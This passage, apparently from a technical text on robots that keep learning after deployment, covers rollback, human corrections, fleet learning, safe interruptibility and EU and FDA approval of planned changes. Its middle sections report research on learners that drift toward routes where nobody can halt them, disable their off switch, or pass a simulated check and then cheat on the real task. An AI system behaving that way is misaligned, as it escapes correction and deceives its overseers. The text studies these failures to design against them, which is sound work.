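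Some systems also test for lost skills. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) checks overall task success, the skill that the update was meant to improve and the skills accepted earlier. Luo and colleagues describe RegenHarness, which releases a candidate update only if it preserves safety, passes regression tests, improves a measure chosen in advance and receives authorisation. The updating program can't weaken these rules. They deployed RegenHarness on a real four-legged robot and documented how it ran, but didn't measure whether its revisions helped.

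### Giving the candidate control

After the offline tests, the candidate can run on the robot without controlling it. It receives the live camera images and proposes commands, which the software logs while the old policy acts. The developer can then count how often the safety layer would have changed the candidate's commands and look at the largest disagreements between the two policies. For the stiff wrist, the developer could check whether the candidate's commands would lower cups more gently. The log wouldn't show what happens after the candidate's first different movement, because the robot continues to follow the old policy.

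Limited use of the candidate policy provides that evidence. The robot might use the candidate only to carry plastic cups at low speed, with a person beside the stop button, and use the old policy for everything else. Where possible, the software should assign tasks to the two policies at random, so that the candidate doesn't look better merely because it ran on quiet mornings.

A short trial can miss a rare failure. If the candidate breaks something in 2% of tasks and does five supervised tasks a day, a week-long trial has only a 51% chance of including a breakage. Reaching 95% takes 149 tasks, or about a month. The developer can shorten the trial by adding the situations most likely to cause trouble, such as wet cups and crowded shelves.

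Once the candidate is in full use, software can monitor it for a drop in performance. Qin and colleagues built a detector that triggered rollback when a skill's reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of 12 damaged updates. The three it missed were all in the same run, where the drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. In another test, the damage lowered rewards by an average of 11% to 22%, depending on the run, and the detector responded only five times out of 12. It raised no false alarms on undamaged policies.

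This detector needs a reward, so a robot without one has to rely on the drift measures, including the regular comparison with the reference policy.

### Rolling back

The software should be able to restore the old version without waiting for approval, because the old version has passed its tests. A person should decide whether the new version ever runs again. The robot also has to wait for a safe moment to switch, such as when it is standing still with an empty gripper. If it is holding a pan, the old version may not be able to continue from the new version's grip.

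Restoring the policy's parameters alone may not restore its behaviour. VANE also saves and restores the state of its optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past gradients. Otherwise a rejected update could influence the next one. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* revises the robot's memory after every policy update, because some notes in the memory depend on what the policy can do. The operator should therefore store the policy, optimiser, memory, scorer, sensor calibration and safety-layer settings as one version and restore those that belong together. If a technician has recalibrated the camera since that version was saved, however, the old calibration would be wrong, and the operator would need to test the old policy with the new calibration.

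The old policy may also work less well than it did, because, as Qin and colleagues note, its competence depends on an environment that may have changed. If the wrist has stiffened further during the trial, the old policy will set cups down even harder than before. In that case, a slow, simple fallback that can put objects down and return to the charger is safer than resuming normal work with the old policy.

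Rollback can't mend a broken glass, a burned hand or a worn gear, return objects to where they were, or recover private recordings that the robot has already sent elsewhere. Luo and colleagues describe how such harms can combine. A robot might crush an object while exploring, and a revised reset routine might then leave the object out of the gripper's reach. If the success detector misses the damage, the software may keep the recording as useful experience.

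Data collected under a bad policy can bring the fault back even after the policy is removed. In one run of a simulated system called SEAR, a faulty success checker was saved, and 91% of the 699 later attempts it marked as successful had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Restoring an earlier policy wouldn't correct those labels. To find the affected recordings and candidates, the developer needs a stored record of each label's source.

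The developer can still use recordings of the bad version to write a new acceptance test that includes the situation the old one missed. But the software should exclude these recordings from the running averages that triggers and alarms use, because a week of bad behaviour could otherwise make the next failure look normal.

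## Supervising a robot that changes and getting it approved

People who work beside a robot see situations that its developer didn't think to include in the acceptance tests. If the robot receives no reward, these people are also its best source of information about mistakes. Suppose the robot tilts a full cup, and its owner takes over the controls and levels the cup. The recording shows that something was going wrong, roughly when it began, and what the robot should have done. A failure label at the end of the attempt would show only that something went wrong.

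### Learning from corrections

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built an early system around such corrections, called Sirius. A person watches the robot work and takes over with a hand controller when it makes a mistake or is about to. Meanwhile, the software trains the next policy on everything recorded so far. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, but some count more than others. Each action gets a weight that depends on its class c:

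$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

P(c) is the share of the recordings that belong to the class, and P*(c) is the share the developers want it to have in training. They set P* to 50% for human corrections. They set it to zero for the 15 robot actions before each correction, because their operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. The shares of the recordings in this example are invented:

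| Kind of action | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human corrections | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Robot actions just before a correction | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 82% | 40% | 0.49 |

Here, one corrected action counts about 20 times as much as an ordinary robot action.

After three rounds, Sirius's success rate without human help was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods' rates. The real tasks were inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. Each method had only one training run and 32 final trials per real task, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. One of the weaker methods was a form of offline reinforcement learning that, unlike Sirius, needed task rewards.

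Recordings of corrections were also the most useful to keep. When Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, about 15% of the total for one task, the policy did at least as well as with all the data, as long as the software discarded the runs with the fewest corrections first.

This makes the supervisor's habits very influential. Each task had one operator, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. A nervous owner who takes over whenever the arm approaches a glass would remove two seconds of good movement from the training data each time.

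### One person and many robots

Sirius needs someone to watch the robot constantly, so it saves little labour if every robot has its own supervisor. *ARMADA* (2025) has robots detect their own failures and call a person, who can then share control of several robots. Over two rounds of fine-tuning, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. *ARMADA* needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve.

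*Learning while Deploying* argues that learning only from corrections wastes much of what a fleet records, including failures, recoveries and partial progress. Its 16 robots therefore also learn from task outcomes, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so someone or something has to judge how every attempt ends. The gains were largest on jobs that take three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, and the learning typically needed only a few hours of robot operation.

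*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses corrections to prepare the first policy and then replaces them with other robots' successes:

1. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for passages that look similar, and typically selects the ten best matches.
3. It trains the shared policy more often on the actions in those passages. It never imitates the failed attempt.

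With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. This is strong evidence that a fleet can improve without new expert corrections. The method still relies on people to label every attempt and reset the scene, and it can't teach a recovery that no robot has ever made, which a person could demonstrate at once.

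### Asking for help

Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a robot that stops when it is unsure what to do. A researcher then guides it through the unfamiliar movement, and the software trains on that example. The new skill goes into an adapter, a separate set of added parameters, so that learning it doesn't overwrite older skills. Ralf Römer, one of the researchers, says the method reduces the amount of training by up to 20%. The press release gives no success rates. It also omits how often the robot carried on when it should have stopped, which matters more for safety because a robot can be wrong without being unsure. The simulated watering robot, for example, treated cacti much like ordinary plants.

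Help requests also become less reliable as the policy improves. Suppose a robot would fail at 40 of every 1,000 tasks. Its detector catches 90% of these failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tasks. The robot makes 84 requests, of which 36, or 43%, are justified. After training, it would fail at only ten tasks. The same detector now makes about 58 requests, of which nine, or 15%, are justified. A person who answers mostly needless requests will probably start to dismiss them.

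The detector therefore has to improve along with the policy. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) retrains both after every round of work, using the latest interventions as labels. But if a tired supervisor dismisses a justified request, the retrained detector may learn not to make it again.

### When the supervisor stops paying attention

People supervising a robot that rarely fails have little to do, so their attention tends to wander. Suppose a robot fails 40 times per 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures, so two reach the household unnoticed. If the robot improves to ten failures per 1,000 tasks but the supervisor then catches only 70%, three reach the household. The logs make the situation look much better than it is, because corrections fall from 38 to seven.

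Missed failures also affect learning. Sirius treats robot actions as acceptable unless a correction follows soon after, so a failure that nobody corrects becomes a training example for the next policy.

An operator can measure a supervisor's attention by having the robot make harmless mistakes at random times, such as reaching for the wrong plastic cup, and counting how often the supervisor reacts. The software must keep these staged mistakes out of the training data. If the supervisor catches too few, shorter shifts or checks of random recordings will probably help more than a reminder to concentrate.

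### The route past the kitchen

Supervision can also teach a robot to avoid the supervisor. Suppose a robot carries laundry to the washing machine, and a completed trip scores 1 through the kitchen and 0.8 through a longer back hallway, where nobody can see the robot. Someone in the kitchen halts half of the kitchen trips and carries the basket themselves. Those trips score 0, so the kitchen average falls to 0.5. A learner that maximises its average score will then choose the hallway, and it will do so whenever the person halts more than one kitchen trip in five.

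The halts lower the score of one route, so training makes the robot take the other route more often. This can happen even if the robot has no intention to escape and no way to represent the person.

It doesn't require a reward signal either. Suppose the robot starts by taking the kitchen route on 90% of its trips, and the software retrains it each week to copy the trips it completed. It completes every hallway trip but only half of its kitchen trips. After n weeks, the share of kitchen trips is

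$$s_n=\frac{0.9\times0.5^n}{0.9\times0.5^n+0.1}$$

| Weeks of retraining | Trips by the kitchen |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

In this example, leaving out halted trips causes the whole shift, though the developer may think it is the neutral choice. Counting each completed kitchen trip twice would correct the shift, because the person halts exactly half of all kitchen trips.

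However, that correction is right only if the halts have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. If a person stops the robot because it keeps brushing past a toddler, it should learn to take another route or slow down. Sirius discards the actions before a correction on the same assumption, that the person stepped in because of what the robot was doing. A robot could therefore have two stop signals, one that means "you did something wrong" and one that means "I need you to stop". Both should stop the robot equally fast, but only the first should count as criticism in training.

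### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to keep interruptions from changing what a robot learns. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay inside, although the owner would rather have it fetch the boxes.

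They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates the value of an action. In the laundry example, the robot reaches the kitchen door and can either go on, which is worth 1, or stand still, which is worth 0. A halt forces it to stand still. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, then value the kitchen route differently (leaving out the discount on later rewards):

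$$Q_{\text{Q-learning}}=\max(1,0)=1,\qquad Q_{\text{Sarsa}}=0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$$

Q-learning assumes that the robot will take the best action available at the door, so the halts don't affect its estimate, and the robot keeps using the kitchen. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so the robot switches to the hallway. Orseau and Armstrong change Sarsa to use the action that its own policy would have chosen without the halt. With this change, the robot stays where people can stop it, but it averages 0.5 per trip instead of 0.8.

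The proof for these algorithms requires the robot to face a finite number of situations, be able to get from any of them to any other, and keep trying every action in each. A robot that breaks a vase violates the second condition, because it can't return to the situation in which the vase was whole. Interruptions must also leave enough room for exploration, so they can't happen every time from the start, although their probability may approach 1. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that somebody has designed a correct reward function, which a robot without a reward signal lacks.

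They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, but no real computer could run that agent. They leave open whether the property extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, and how to handle scheduled stops. A robot should prepare for these. If the power goes off at 2 a.m., for example, it should put the basket down before then.

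The question about policy search matters for current robots. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient, a family of methods that includes PPO, among the methods that need changes to be safely interruptible. TT-VLA updates its policy with a version of PPO, but it scores each action only by the immediate change in estimated progress. Halting the robot in the kitchen therefore wouldn't lower the score of its earlier turn towards the kitchen. A version that counted long-term results probably would penalise that turn.

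### Ignoring the off switch and ignoring damage

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
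|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action that actually followed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Like ordinary Sarsa, they account for the off switch and so learn to disable it. The algorithms that leave the switch alone do so because they ignore anything that changes their actions. They therefore also ignore the effects of the whisky, which for a robot are equivalent to the effects of wearing out its own wrist.

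Langlois and Everitt suggest that the designer can avoid this tradeoff by having the learner treat damage as part of the world and a halt as something outside it. This works for simple cases, but the software has to distinguish damage from a halt. A log of who or what stopped each movement would provide the information it needs.

Another of their experiments shows that an agent can pass an acceptance test in simulation and still cheat on the real task. The agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and a flaw in the reward meant that cheating increased the agent's reward in both. Before a real task, a supervisor ran the policy in simulation and aborted the task if the policy cheated. Q-learning cheated in both settings, so the supervisor caught it every time. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that completed the simulated task properly and cheated on the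 real one.

The algorithm kept that policy because policies that passed the check and then cheated scored highest. Nobody programmed it to deceive the supervisor. This danger arises when a learner's score depends on passing the test, so a developer should keep acceptance results out of the training objective and change some of the test scenes between candidates.

### Learners that change their own data

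In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a related problem, in which a learner can improve its score by changing its surroundings to make its task easier instead of getting better at the task. For example, a robot that has to predict what its camera will see could stay in an empty hallway instead of learning more about the kitchen.

In one very simple test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This cheating raises the current squared error by at least 0.25 on average and lowers the next one by σ², the variance of the other number. It can therefore reduce the total error over time if σ² is greater than 0.25.

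A program trained by ordinary gradient steps almost never cheated by making its own future easier, because each step lowers only the present error. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future easier then scored well and were copied. Large populations often failed the test, especially when replacement was frequent.

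In a second test, an agent could take a small loss now to receive a larger reward at the next step. The designers set it to maximize only immediate reward, so it should have avoided the loss. Q-learning without population-based training still took the loss about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, it tended to take a new loss just as the reward for the previous one arrived, and the algorithm credited that reward to the new action. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards is therefore a useful but unreliable precaution.

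Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further. For robots, this would mean moving policies between homes, which would also defeat the purpose of adapting each policy to its own home.

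### What remains when the robot only predicts

A purely predictive objective removes some of these problems. PAD's gradient steps change how the robot interprets images it has already recorded. These steps don't reward the robot for going where the next image will be easier to predict, or for avoiding a person who might halt it. In this respect, PAD resembles the program that passed Krueger and colleagues' first test.

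Halts still change what the robot learns, though. If a person stops the robot at the kitchen door, it records few images of the kitchen, so its image processing adapts less well to that room. Its driving there may get worse, which leads to more halts. This may look as if the robot is avoiding the kitchen, even though it isn't.

The incentive can also return through the rest of the system. Suppose a developer compares 20 adapting robots every week and copies the one with the lowest prediction error to the others. A robot that works among people has an error of 0.30, and one that spends its time in an empty hallway has 0.10. The developer copies the hallway robot, although no gradient step trained it to seek out hallways. Testing every candidate on the same recordings, as VANE does with its shadow copies, removes this advantage. Curiosity creates a different problem because the robot chooses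 actions to earn a bonus for what it discovers. A halt reduces that bonus, so the robot can learn to avoid halts, as it can with any other reward.

### One fault everywhere, or a different robot in every home

When every robot in a fleet runs the same policy, they all have the same faults. Suppose an update makes robots break something once in 500 tasks, and each robot does 20 tasks a day. One robot would break something about every 25 days, but a fleet of 96 would do so almost four times a day. The operator would have a 98% chance of seeing a breakage on the first day, but by then every household would have the faulty version. Releasing the update in stages limits how many households receive it before the fault is noticed.

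*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of risk "monoculture", in which a subtle flaw in a dominant model turns up everywhere. Data can also spread a fault. If someone mislabels a failed attempt as a success, *Learning from Fleet Experience* may select it as a good example for other robots' failures. Halting one robot can affect others too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting agents may change the joint policy that a central server learns for all of them. A family that often halts its robot in the kitchen could thus change the routes robots take in other homes.

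If each robot learns separately, a fault in one doesn't spread to the others, but nobody has tested the policy that any particular household is using. The robots can't pool their trials, so testing 96 policies with 300 five-minute trials each would take 2,400 robot-hours. A pattern of accidents is also harder to recognise when every robot is different.

A reasonable compromise is to share and test the main policy centrally and let each robot adjust only a few values within a tested range. The operator must still record which version each robot is running, because a shared policy doesn't guarantee identical versions. The 96-robot fleet also had a local fault every 22 minutes on average. These faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, but they were so frequent that a learning problem could go unnoticed among them.

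### What the European rules require

Product approval traditionally applies to a design that stays the same. Goemans and colleagues argue that continual learning weakens any oversight based mainly on tests before release, because a safe model could later become unsafe if it learns from poisoned data or loses its safety training. European and American rules partly address this by allowing planned changes to be approved in advance.

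The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It is strictest about machine learning that affects a safety function, such as stopping an arm near a person. If a system that performs such a function has "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. A robot that keeps retraining its person detector probably needs this assessment if the detector decides when the arm stops, but one that learns a better way to fold towels doesn't if a fixed safety layer protects people.

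The regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
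- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings during learning if this could create a hazard.

These requirements are a reason to design the robot so that no gradient step can change its force limits, distance rules or stop button. Some household appliances fall under other EU product laws, so the maker of a home robot first has to find out which law applies.

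The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, which can include AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The growing preference for the back hallway is such a loop, at least on a broad reading of "biased". Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which is the problem of the inattentive supervisor.

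Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. But a change made by a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exception covers changes to the system and to its performance, so a plan containing only "the robot will improve with use" would be too vague.

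The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The negotiations also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, so a robot manufacturer should check the amended text to see whether Articles 15 and 43 apply directly to its product.

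### Approving a range of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed model for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. The agency's guidance asks for three parts:

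- A description of the planned changes, including whether software will make them automatically and whether they will be the same on every device.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Most robots aren't medical devices, but the approach suits them well because it requires the developer to state in advance what may change, by how much, and what evidence will be enough. The plan should still require each update to be compared with the original reference policy, and approving a protocol in advance doesn't make a weak test more informative.

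### Does the wrist correction need a new assessment?

Suppose the robot with the stiff wrist works in a hotel kitchen. Its software raises the multiplier on the wrist's commands from 1.0 to 1.1, which is within the range of 0.8 to 1.2 tested before release. The manufacturer has described that range in its technical documentation and put the force limit on a separate controller.

This update shouldn't need a fresh assessment. It doesn't change a safety function, and the manufacturer planned for it, so it isn't a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. Where the AI Act applies, the update falls within the changes the provider determined in advance. It would also fit an American-style plan, as long as the robot passes the protocol's checks.

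Other ways of correcting the same fault could lead to a different answer:

| Update | Is a fresh assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The factor rises to 1.1, within the tested range | No, if the documentation covers the range and the robot passes the planned checks |
| The factor rises to 1.4 | The advance approval no longer covers it. The manufacturer must work out whether the change creates a new hazard or affects compliance, and should test it as a new version |
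| Retraining changes the policy's image encoder, but person detection stays separate | Not necessarily, if the approved plan specifies the data, tests and limits. Without such a plan, it depends on whether the change affects safety or compliance |
| Retraining changes an encoder that also detects people | Yes, unless the independent assessment already covered this change, because it alters a safety function |

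The legal definitions leave room for judgement in the middle two rows. EU machinery law, for example, counts an unplanned change as substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for new protective measures. To avoid a dispute after an accident, a manufacturer should write down its reasoning before releasing the update.

A robot can need repair even when it is operating within its approved range. If the factor reaches the limit of 1.2 and stays there, the software can't compensate for further wear, and the robot needs a mechanic.
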